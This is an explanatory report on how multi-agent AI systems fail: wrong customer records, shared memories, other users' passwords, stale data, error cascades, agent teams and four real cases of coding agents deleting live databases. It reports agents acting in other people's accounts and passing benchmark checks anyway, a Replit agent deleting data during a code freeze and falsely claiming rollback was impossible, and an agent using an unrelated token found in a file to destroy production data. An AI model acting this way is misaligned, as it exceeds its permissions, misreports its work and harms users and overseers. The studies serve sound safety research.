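The retail test put the same problem into a full conversation. It used tau-bench, a benchmark in which a model plays the customer of an online shop. The shop's customer lookup takes a name and a zip code and returns the first match. No two customers in the original tasks shared both, so those tasks could not reveal this weakness. Zhao and colleagues added a namesake with the same zip code to 87 tasks and ran 13 earlier agents with this lookup and three alternatives. The figures below are for a simulated customer who knew their own street, averaged over runs in which the namesake came first in the database and runs in which it came second.

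| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the namesake's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the first match | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Returns every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Returns every match with the street partly masked | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Returns an account only if the street matches | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |
| (No namesake exists) | – | – | 66.0% |

The first row overstates how well agents performed, because nothing could go wrong in the half of the runs where the right customer came first. When the namesake came first, agents completed only 11.8% of tasks. Two of the newest models, tested on 40 of the tasks, also changed the namesake's account in about one conversation in five.

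Returning every match prevented most of the wrong changes but exposed the second customer's profile, because agents opened both profiles to tell them apart. Masking mostly shifted the leak to the agent's question, where it read out options such as "7** Park Avenue". This revealed the namesake's street in nearly two thirds of the conversations where that was possible.

The street check hides both accounts until the customer gives a street that matches one of them. Its two zeros follow from that design if the customer is truthful, so the informative result is in the last column, which shows that the extra question did not reduce task completion. A shop would still need to authenticate customers, because anyone who knows Marta's address could pass the check.

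Asking the user a question helps only if the answer can distinguish between the accounts. The two newest models made 14 changes after questioning which account was right. Ten of those changes followed an answer that couldn't identify the right account, and none followed an answer that did. If both Martas live in the same postcode, the answer to "Can you confirm your postcode?" is reassuring but doesn't show which account is the right one.

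Lookups that return a single match seem to be less common in real products than in benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 lookup tools, including MCP connectors. About two in five of the connectors and toolkit tools that limited their results gave no sign that more records existed. But nearly all of them returned at least ten records, so two customers with the same name would both appear, though a shop with a dozen customers called Maria Garcia could still run into the limit. Of the four tools that clearly returned only the first match, three belonged to benchmarks. The researchers chose the sample by hand, so it doesn't give a reliable rate.

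### One customer's preferences in another's task

An agent that has the correct record can still be given the wrong instructions. Many systems save notes from past conversations. When a new task arrives, software searches for notes that look relevant and copies them into the agent's context. If everyone's notes are in one store, the closest match can be a note about somebody else.

In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call the result unintentional cross-user contamination and distinguish three types by what the agent carries over.

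| Type | What one user established | What happened to a later user |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The main Slack channel is only for official announcements | The agent posted a survey in a smaller channel, though the user had asked for the most popular one |
| Data processing | Costs should be rounded to whole numbers | The agent rounded costs that needed full precision |
| Procedure | Messages with links don't count as user activity | The agent ranked users by message count but left out every message with a link |

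The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the person who introduced it. They paired each convention with up to three related tasks from another user, keeping only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the convention in memory. The agent ran on GPT-4o in two kinds of system. One answered questions about hospital databases and stored past questions with the code that answered them. The other worked in a simulated Slack workspace and kept everyone's conversations in a shared context.

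The convention changed the later user's result in 60% and 71% of runs on the two hospital databases and in 57% on Slack. These figures are high because the researchers designed each convention to cause an error in a related task. Such a pairing of a harmful note with a vulnerable task is probably much rarer in an ordinary office. GPT-4o is also an old model, but *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* found that all 20 models it tested were susceptible to contamination across sessions, at rates from 20% to 100%.

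On one hospital database, 98% of the failures were wrong answers that gave no sign of a problem. On the other, which had a more complicated structure, 41% of the failures were visible because the borrowed code often produced no answer.

Yang and colleagues had a model remove personal preferences and local rules from each conversation before storing it. Contamination fell from 57% to 6% on Slack, but only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41% on the hospital databases. There, the model removed the sentence about rounding from the note but left the rounding command in the stored code, which the agent then copied.

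In the shop, a customer who was double charged might ask for store credit instead of a card refund, and the agent might save the note "resolve double charges with store credit". The note is true of that customer, but the next customer with a double charge gets store credit without asking for it.

Labelling each note with its source doesn't reliably stop agents from acting on the wrong record. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, built a memory that showed agents other users' preferences, marked them as hints from someone else and told the agents not to apply them. It also reserved seven of every ten places for the current user's own preferences. The researchers audited failed tasks and still found agents applying other users' preferences.

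Their alternative shares general experience, such as how to complete a type of task, but retrieves preferences only from the current user's own store. On a coding test scored from 0 to 100, Gemma 4 scored 57.6 with this method, up from 50.1 when it also saw other users' preferences. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 63.0 to 69.0, and the two other models gained less than two points. For the shop, "check whether the second charge has settled" is worth sharing between customers, but "pay in store credit" is one customer's preference.

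Keeping the stores apart also protects private data. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users in which a search of pooled memory returned one user's data to another. Separate stores blocked this, as did filtering notes by owner or checking the owner of each note after retrieval.

### Another customer's password

The most dangerous thing an agent can take from another user's notes is a password, because it carries the authority to act. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, measured this in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. They separated three events: another user's credential reaches the agent's context (*E*), the agent acts with it (*B*), and the other user's account changes (*S*). In their set-up each event requires the one before it, so

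*Pr(S) = Pr(E) · Pr(B | E) · Pr(S | B)*.

When all users' 763 logins were kept in one store, a search for relevant notes retrieved somebody else's login for 84.7% of the apps that tasks required. But agents seldom used one. When the notes described past sessions, DeepSeek Flash acted in another person's account in none of 60 tasks. When the notes were worded as facts about the current user, it did so in three of 60, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30. A study that counted only how often searches retrieved another user's login would therefore greatly overstate the harm.

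So and colleagues then built a harder test to find out when agents do misuse a login. They replaced the user's login for one app with another person's working login and varied only the memory's wording about that login. The table shows how many of 35 runs used the other person's account, for five of the seven models.

| Wording of the login in memory | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
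|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record from "my previous sessions", no owner named | 31 | 31 | 28 | 33 | 28 |
| The same record with the owner's name at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Note about an earlier session, no owner named | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| The same note with the owner named in the sentence | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All seven models used the unlabelled record in 80 to 94% of runs, and they changed the other person's account in up to 43%. These errors are partly understandable, because the memory presented the login as the user's own and the only clue that it belonged to someone else was a username that didn't match the user's name. The test shows the effect of wording under bad conditions and does not estimate how often this happens in practice.

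The last two rows give the most useful comparison because they differ only in whether the notes name the owner. Across two sets of tasks and all seven models, naming the owner cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. It also worked when usernames were phone numbers, so the agents weren't just matching names with usernames. Adding an instruction to use only the requester's credentials was much less effective, leaving 13 misuses out of 35 for DeepSeek and 25 for Sonnet.

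Notes that name a login's owner lowered the number of completed tasks by three to five per model when the memory contained only the user's own logins. When the notes wrongly named the requester as the owner of the other person's login, DeepSeek used that login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19. The system should therefore take the owner's name from an authenticated session rather than from the text of a conversation.

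Whether the memory also held the user's own login mattered at least as much. When it held both that login and someone else's, misuse fell from 31 of 35 runs to one for DeepSeek and none for Sonnet. An agent is therefore more likely to use someone else's login when serving a new customer, who has no stored login yet, than when serving a regular customer.

In 29 runs, agents used another person's account and still passed the benchmark's official check. In one of them, DeepSeek used the other person's saved card to buy the earbuds the user had asked for, and passed all nine tests.

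### Targets outside the call

A tool call may not name the target it acts on. For example, the shop's refund call contains a charge number and an amount, and it is the same for the test payment service and the live one. A setting in the connector determines which service receives it.

Other commands also depend on the environment they run in. "Delete the folder `build`" removes the `build` folder inside whichever folder the program is currently in. If an earlier command moved the program to another project, the same command deletes that project's `build` folder instead. A database command goes to the database named in the connection string, a line of configuration that holds the server's address and often a login. If a developer copies the live system's settings to a test machine and forgets to change that line, an agent that clears out "test data" will delete real customers' orders. Mistakes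 about the environment have destroyed live data in real incidents.

The model may never see any of these settings. Developers usually keep connection strings and keys out of the context so that an agent can't reveal them. That is sensible, but it also means the agent can't notice when a setting is wrong.

The argument about hidden matches also applies to environments. If the test and live services return identical payloads, an agent is equally likely to issue the refund in both, however careful it is. Including the environment's name in the payload would let the agent check which service it is using.

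Agents that seem isolated because they run in separate browser sessions can still change the same data. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examined the software that runs browser agents on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. Each agent gets its own session, but the sessions use the configured addresses and accounts, and a new session doesn't create a new database.

Agents often don't look up their surroundings even when they can. After logging in to another person's account in So and colleagues' first set of tasks, DeepSeek looked up whose profile it was in 12 of 98 runs and Sonnet in 5 of 116. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 173 tasks with simulated versions of apps such as Slack and Instagram, where the tools depend on the user's account. Even GPT-5 had trouble finding information that was in the environment but not in the instruction.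 Neither study measured how often agents act in the wrong environment, so its frequency is much less clear than that of wrong records. But relying on agents to check where they are looks like a weak safeguard.

### The gap between checking and acting

A target can also become wrong between the agent's check and its action. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It arises when a program acts on information it read earlier without checking whether that information has changed.

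At 10:00 the order specialist finds that charge 7732 is a duplicate. At 10:04 the customer, tired of waiting, phones the shop, and an employee refunds the charge by bank transfer. At 10:05 the payments specialist refunds it again, to the card. The customer has now received 48 euros too much, even though the order specialist read correct data, the handoff was accurate and the refund went to the right person.

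In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for this gap in 66 tasks from an existing benchmark for banking, travel, Slack and office work. In 56 of them, the agent had to read something and later act on the assumption that it hadn't changed. Lilienthal and Hong labelled the tasks by hand and counted every case where a change could matter, so the figure shows how many tasks allow this error, not how often agents make it. In the Slack tasks, an average of 1.7 seconds passed between a GPT-4o agent's first and second calls.

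Whether 1.7 seconds matters depends on how often the data changes. If changes arrive at random at an average rate *λ*, the probability of at least one during a gap of length *t* is

*1 − e^(−λt)*.

If an order changes once a day on average, the probability that it changes during a 1.7-second gap is about 1 in 50,000. The probability rises to 8% if the refund waits two hours for a manager's approval, and to 39% if it waits twelve hours overnight. Handoffs, queues and approvals therefore matter far more than the speed of the model. Real changes are also less random than the formula assumes. For example, a customer who was charged twice is especially likely to phone the shop or contact the bank while the agents are working on the case.

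Lilienthal and Hong cut the gap between the two calls from 1.7 to 0.07 seconds by combining them into one tool. This works for fixed sequences, but the model no longer reads the first result before the second call runs, so ordinary code has to make any decision that depends on that result. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans only reduced their number from 55 to 53.

A browser agent can identify the right record and still act on the wrong one, because the page can change before it acts. As *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains, scripts, timers and network responses keep changing the page after the agent captures it and while it chooses an action. The browser then applies the action to the current page. If a new order appears at the top of a list, for example, the button the agent chose may move, and the click may land on the button for a different order.

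The data can also be out of date before the agent reads it. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, point out that copies of a database lag behind the original, and that a call can time out after the change has gone through. If a call to issue a refund times out this way, the agent may conclude that the refund failed and issue it again.

But not every change makes an action wrong. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a data snapshot that an agent has read as validated and ready for release. The snapshot gets a new version number if someone adds an audit entry or if it fails a later validation. It is still safe to release after the audit entry, but not after the failed validation. An agent that stops at every change would stop in both cases. In the shop, a new delivery note on the order shouldn't block Marta's refund, but a refund by another member of staff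 should.

Permission can also go out of date, even when the record stays the same. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes how a newer approval can replace an older one between the check and the action. For example, a manager might approve a card refund of 48 euros, then learn that the second charge is only pending and replace the approval with an instruction to wait. If the payments specialist looked up the charge again before acting, it would find the same charge and amount, so it would have to recheck the approval to learn that it should wait.

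## How far does one error spread, and would a single agent be safer?

A second specialist can catch the first one's mistake or build on it. How often each happens determines how far an error spreads and whether a team of specialists is safer than one agent with all the tools.

### Chain arithmetic

If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds with probability

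*p^n*.

Ten steps at 95% each give about 60%. Now add a check after each step that catches and repairs a share *c* of the errors. A step then fails only if it goes wrong and the check misses it, so the chain succeeds with probability

*(1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))^n*.

If the check repairs 80% of errors, the failure rate per step drops from 5% to 1%, and all ten steps succeed about 90% of the time. For the four components that handle the shop's refund, the same check raises the success rate from 81% to 96%.

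The formula is a good reason to be wary of long chains, but it assumes that steps fail independently, and real steps rarely do. Some requests are harder than others, so errors cluster on the hard ones. In the extreme case, every step fails on the same 5% of requests, and a ten-step chain succeeds 95% of the time, as often as a single step, which is far better than the 60% the formula gives.

The formula is more likely to be too optimistic about checks. A checker that runs on the same model as the specialist tends to have the same blind spots, and one that reads the same database gets the same stale data. Suppose half of all errors have a cause that also affects the checker, so it misses all of those but catches and repairs 80% of the rest. It then repairs only 40% of all errors, and ten steps succeed 74% of the time instead of 90%. In the shop, an order specialist and a payments specialist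 that both read an hour-old copy of the order will agree with each other even if the order has since changed.

The formula also treats every uncaught error as final, although a later agent may still notice it and recover. How often that happens has to be measured experimentally.

### How far an injected error travels

The cascade radius is the number of later stages that one error corrupts. Chen and colleagues measured it in OrchestraBench by planting faults in a chain of calculations, where each stage uses the previous stage's result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through all the stages, and the prompts introduced one of five faults from MAST. The researchers then presented the same calculations as a loan approval with four roles, including a risk analyst and a compliance officer. Each figure below comes from 30 runs.

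| Injected fault | Correct result, arithmetic | Correct result, loan approval | Cascade radius, arithmetic | Cascade radius, loan approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tool call | 100% | 70% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Ambiguous delegation | 30% | 40% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Polluted context | 0% | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| Conflicting outputs | 0% | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| Premature action | 0% | 0% | 2 | 2 |

The model recovered from failed tool calls by doing the sums itself, which wouldn't help a payments specialist that needs a charge number. When an instruction was ambiguous, the model sometimes guessed the intended operation. It never recovered from the last three faults. On the arithmetic, Claude Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 didn't recover from them either, except that Opus got the right result in 10% of runs with conflicting outputs.

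Retrying didn't repair these hidden faults either, because the fault was still in the prompt on the second attempt. The model repeated the error, and the retry only delayed its detection.

In a larger experiment with 750 runs, Chen and colleagues varied the length of the chain. Averaged over the four faults other than the failed tool call, the cascade radius rose steadily from 0.9 with three stages to 4.7 with seven. Much of that growth follows from the design. Each stage needs the previous stage's number, so an uncorrected error spoils every later result, and a longer chain has more of them. Polluted context, conflicting outputs and premature action reached the maximum possible radius at every length. Ambiguous delegation stayed below it, at 3.7 out of a possible 5 with seven stages, because the model sometimes recovered.

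So the experiment shows that a model given bad input rarely rejected it, not that errors grow stronger as they travel. A single Claude agent also played all the roles. In a real system, some stages don't depend on each other, so a wrong postal address would spoil a shipping label but not a card refund.

In a follow-up test, the model had permission to correct anomalies and also received the true value from the previous stage. It recovered from 67% of the hidden faults. With the same permission but without the true value, it recovered from 8%, about as often as with no special instructions. This suggests that letting the shop's payments specialist look up the charges itself would help more than telling it to watch for mistakes.

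### Do later agents correct errors or add to them?

Errors do not always grow along a chain. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, had two or three models answer factual questions in turn. Each model saw the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored each one from 0 (factually supported) to 1 (unsupported). In the chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

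In 54.6% of transitions from one answer to the next, the second model corrected or weakened an unsupported claim, and it made one worse in only 7.3%. But in 15.2%, it deleted a claim or damaged a correct one. Factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9% over the three answers, apparently because the later models removed some true statements along with the false ones.

A serious problem with this comparison is that the models evidently always answered in the same order, with GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B last. GPT-5.3's average score is identical to the average for all first answers, and Llama's is identical to the average for the last answers in the three-model chains. The fall in the score could therefore mean that Llama makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3, rather than that models correct each other. The change in accuracy has the same problem. A single model that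 answered directly was right slightly more often (79.2%) than the chain of three, and one with retrieved documents was right more often still (79.8%).

Even if the correction is real, specialists may not get the same chance to make it. These models all had the original question and could answer it themselves. A payments specialist that receives only a charge number and an amount is more like the main agents in Yang and colleagues' tests, which nearly always accepted a sub-agent's false report.

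In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 kinds of fault into three existing systems. The first, MetaGPT, writes code in a fixed sequence of roles. The second, Table-Critic, answers questions about tables and has a judge that sends faulty answers back for revision. The third, Camel, pairs two agents, which in this study shopped on a simulated website. The researchers took the tasks each system could solve without a fault and measured the share it still solved with one.

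The most striking result came from a fault called blind trust, in which an agent is told to accept another agent's output without checking it, and errors are then put into that output. MetaGPT and Camel solved none of their tasks. In Table-Critic, where the judge received this instruction, the system solved 70.6% of its tasks with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3% with GPT-5, the stronger model. GPT-5 followed the instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked the output anyway.

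Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, concludes that developers need agents that can question their inputs. That is sensible advice, but the researchers had told the agents to trust those inputs. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-5 accepts another agent's errors without such an instruction. It is better evidence that an instruction such as "treat the order specialist's findings as final" is dangerous, especially with an obedient model.

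With other faults, the stronger model helped. When the researchers planted false facts in MetaGPT, it still solved 45.3% of tasks with GPT-5 and 23.3% with DeepSeek-V3. The system's design also seemed to matter. After a faulty plan, MetaGPT's success fell as low as 43.8%, while Table-Critic, which criticizes and revises its work in a loop, stayed above 89%. When an agent's output lost essential information, MetaGPT stayed above 90% because later agents could find it in a shared pool of messages. Camel, which has no such pool, fell to about 67%. Some of these gaps may exist because the three systems did different tasks. A coding agent can also run its code and see an error, while a shopping agent often has no similar check.

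### Groups that agree too early

The failed debates that Pitre and colleagues studied differ from the successful ones in how the groups reached agreement, as well as in recovery. The table compares 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination error | 14% | 53% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
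| Keeping a wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |

The link between failure and poor recovery is partly true by definition, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to correct at least one error. The model that labelled the errors for this comparison wasn't told how each debate ended, which reduces bias in the labels, but a wrong framing that persists usually reveals the outcome.

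Errors of agreement became more common in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers. Debates that began with a wrong majority stayed wrong about twice as often as they recovered, except on medical questions, where more recovered than stayed wrong. A correct minority changed the group's answer in 5.8% of debates and failed to change it in 13.5%.

Several agents that repeat one error can look like several witnesses. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this with a term in which the chance of adopting an error rises with every neighbour that mentions it. In the simplest case, an agent adopts an error from any one message with probability *a*, so after *k* messages the probability is

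*1 − (1 − a)^k*.

If each message has a 30% chance (*a*) of convincing the agent, three messages convince it 66% of the time, even if all three come from the same faulty lookup.

Increasing the number of agents in the debates from three to seven produced no significant drop in failures. Reasoning errors became less common, but groups overruled correct minorities more often. Teams built on a single model had more recovery failures than mixed teams, which fits the idea that agents using the same model share blind spots. Pitre and colleagues reduced failures far more by letting agents search for documents, which cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts.

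These findings are about debate, where every agent works on the same question. In delegation, each specialist sees a different part of the task, so there may be no majority to join or oppose. The finding about evidence probably applies to delegation better than the findings about majorities do, because a specialist also needs evidence beyond another agent's word.

### When the whole task is nobody's job

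People are less likely to step in during an emergency when others are present, partly because each can leave it to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in teams of Claude agents.

In the main experiment, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the software to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no solution could meet both goals. Either one agent did all the work, or a project manager divided it among eight coders. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished software caught.

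With Claude Mythos Preview, the team scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models don't always make worse teams, though. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, while teams using the other models scored 12 to 17 points lower than the single agent. So a developer can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of the single model, or from how the same team did on another task.

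To find the cause, the researchers had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete system, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, teams did these things less often than the single agent. Coders tended to stay within their own modules even when they saw a harmful result. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 points to 4 when the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, so the behaviours statistically explained 84% of the advantage.

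That is a plausible explanation, though 84% is probably too precise. The model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the safety gap between teams and a single agent, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two strongest models. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and one coder became the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought the teams back to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task. On the recommender, it brought them within a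 few points for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

Of the two parts, only the lead made it more likely that an agent would test the complete system and find harm. The document still raised the safety score, apparently by making the agents' decisions more cautious.

These tasks forced a choice between safety and cost, so we can't infer much about mistaken refunds from the size of the gap. But the shop divides its work in a similar way, and no agent checks that the customer ends up paying exactly once unless a developer assigns it that job. That agent also needs access to the order and payment systems and the authority to stop the refund.

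### Teams and single agents with equal resources

A team often beats a single agent in a demonstration because it has more tools, more text to read or more computing time. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov take up Ao and colleagues' criticism that most published comparisons have this flaw, so the gain may come from the extra information rather than the division of work.

The largest attempt at a fair comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Google and MIT. It tested a single agent and four team designs on six benchmarks, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It kept the tools and task prompts the same and matched the total number of working steps. The table shows average success rates for a single agent and for a team whose orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.

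| Benchmark | Single agent | Team with orchestrator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 35% | 63% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | −1% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 51% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | −19% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | −50% |

The average change over all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%, but individual results varied greatly. Financial research divides naturally, since one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting in Minecraft is harder to divide. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and finished. The team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting needed doing, and used up its budget on messages.

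Kim and colleagues also propose that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent solves more than about 45% of tasks. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the number is more precise than the evidence supports. It relies on a statistical term linking the single agent's success to the number of agents, and that term was no longer clearly significant after stricter corrections. Some results also don't fit the rule. A team whose members discussed the problem directly gained 6% on the office tasks, although the single agent already solved 63% of them, and the orchestrated team did worse than the single agent on the command-line tasks, although the single agent solved only 34%.

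The study also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and that an orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. These factors estimate, from the text of the runs, how much extra work the coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53.4% that single agents failed. Teams with an orchestrator failed 53.7%, almost the same as a single agent, but took 28 turns on average, compared with seven for a single agent.

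Nechepurenko and Shuvalov ran a smaller test with Claude Opus 4.6. They compared five ways of coordinating agents to forecast the outcomes of 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with the same tools and prompt template and without web search. No difference between any two designs was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A test of 100 questions could easily miss a moderate difference, so the result doesn't prove that the designs are equally good. Developers would need a larger test to detect such a difference reliably.

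A team can also lose some of its work when an agent combines the results. Meiklejohn describes Silo-Bench, a set of 1,620 experiments in which each agent held part of the information needed for a problem. The agents exchanged the right pieces but often failed to put them together. Chen and colleagues cite a similar loss on difficult science questions, where at least one agent had the right answer in 95.5% of cases but the group gave it in 87.4%. Some of those right answers were presumably lucky guesses that no orchestrator could have recognised, so the group could not have recovered the whole difference.

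### When separate specialists are worth it

The equal-resources comparison doesn't test one of the main reasons for using specialists, which is that each can have a shorter list of tools. Kim and colleagues gave every design the same tools, and no benchmark had more than 16. Anthropic warns about agents choosing the wrong tool once they have about 20. A company with 60 similar-looking operations across three systems may well gain from dividing them among specialists, even if dividing six tools would be pointless. Kim and colleagues found some sign that teams lose efficiency as the number of tools rises, but only one benchmark had more than seven, so this is weak evidence against specialists with separate tool sets.

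Besides keeping out irrelevant material, separate contexts can keep a mistake from spreading. If one agent misreads a customer's order history, the misreading can't influence the payments specialist unless it enters the handoff. But MetaGPT recovered lost information because its agents could read a shared record, and isolated agents can't do that. A good compromise is to keep the handoff short and give the receiving agent a way to look up the original data.

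Permissions are a stronger reason for using separate agents. An order specialist without a refund tool can't issue a refund, whatever it outputs. Ordinary code can put similar limits on a single agent, for example by blocking refunds until a lookup has succeeded, but giving each specialist its own login makes the limits easier to enforce and inspect.

Independent checking may be the best reason to use more than one agent. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* tested what happens when one agent in a team makes deliberate mistakes. Performance fell by 5.5% in teams where one agent directed two others that could talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two structures. Letting agents challenge each other's outputs and adding an inspector to review and correct messages recovered up to 96.4% of the errors. That is the best case, and the reviewers'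 disappointing results in the sepsis experiment show that a second agent doesn't guarantee it. OrchestraBench and the debates suggest that a checker does best when it has its own information.

For the double charge, a single agent is probably the safer starting point. The task needs perhaps half a dozen tools, and each step depends on the one before, so little can be done in parallel. Each handoff between agents would also be a chance to lose the charge number. A second agent is worth adding if it reads the payment records itself and can stop the refund. A dispute that needs evidence from a courier, a bank and a warehouse is a better case for specialists, since three agents can collect it at the same time.

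## What do real incidents show?

Real incidents can show which faults do damage in ordinary use, which experiments can't do because researchers choose the faults they plant. Accounts of real incidents are often incomplete, though, and sometimes contradict each other. In four of the best-documented cases, a coding agent destroyed a live database, and the people involved have explained how it happened.

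### Four deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway. According to SaaStr, the preview version of the application and the live site shared one database, so the credentials the agent used for development also let it delete real records.

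Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that NDTV reproduced, and Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones. Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had run the commands because it panicked over empty query results. It also told him, falsely, that a rollback was impossible, but SaaStr recovered the data.

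Alexey Grigorev lost the database behind DataTalks.Club, a site for data courses, on 26 February 2026, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata). He was using Anthropic's agent Claude Code to move another website to AWS, Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a state file. Claude had advised him to keep the new site separate from the setup that already ran the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

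The Terraform state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and began to create duplicates of what was already there. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. He also copied over his old Terraform folder so that the agent could compare the two. When the agent unpacked the folder, the old state file, which listed the live platform, replaced the new one. The agent then proposed running `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform should remove what it had created.

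Grigorev found the agent's explanation logical and let the command run. It deleted the live database, which held two and a half years of coursework, along with the network around it and the automatic backups. Grigorev had let the agent run Terraform with access to the live account, so it didn't need to look for a credential. AWS staff found a backup that he couldn't see in his own console and restored the database 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev blames himself for delegating the command, but he was also watching the agent as it worked and had accepted its explanation.

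PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. To do this, it used an access token, which is a password for software, that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed the deletion of live data. The deletion took nine seconds and included the backups stored in the same volume.

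Reports disagree about this credential. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, writes that the agent was allowed to operate with production-level access. Railway's account supports Crane's version. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine. Crane was publicly blaming Railway for the loss, so Railway had little reason to repeat his version unless it was true. Crane writes that PocketOS couldn't have used a weaker token because Railway offered no way to limit one, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious.

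PocketOS first restored a backup that was three months old. The next day, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, and Crane helped reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April, he announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*). Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the agent called an interface that deleted volumes immediately.

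The fourth case, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates to 28 July 2026, was a personal project. A developer asked Claude Opus 5 to fix a website's database and gave it direct access to the live one. The database tool Prisma can check changes using a "shadow" database, a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that the agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow.

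Prisma then reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. It rebuilt them from outdated instructions that left out two of the tables. The agent noticed, stopped and told the developer, who recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources. Two days later, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) announced a version of Prisma with no reset command and no shadow database.

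All four agents used genuine credentials, and the destructive commands worked as designed. At DataTalks.Club and in the Prisma case, a file or a setting determined what the command would destroy. Recovery depended partly on luck. Neither Grigorev nor Crane knew about the copy that saved the data, and both had to consider that the data might be gone for good.

### Testing a cause with a matched control

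An incident report describes one outcome and a suspected cause, but nobody can rerun the incident without that cause to check whether it was responsible. At Replit, the suspected cause was the shared database, though a model error or a misunderstood task might have done the same damage with separate databases.

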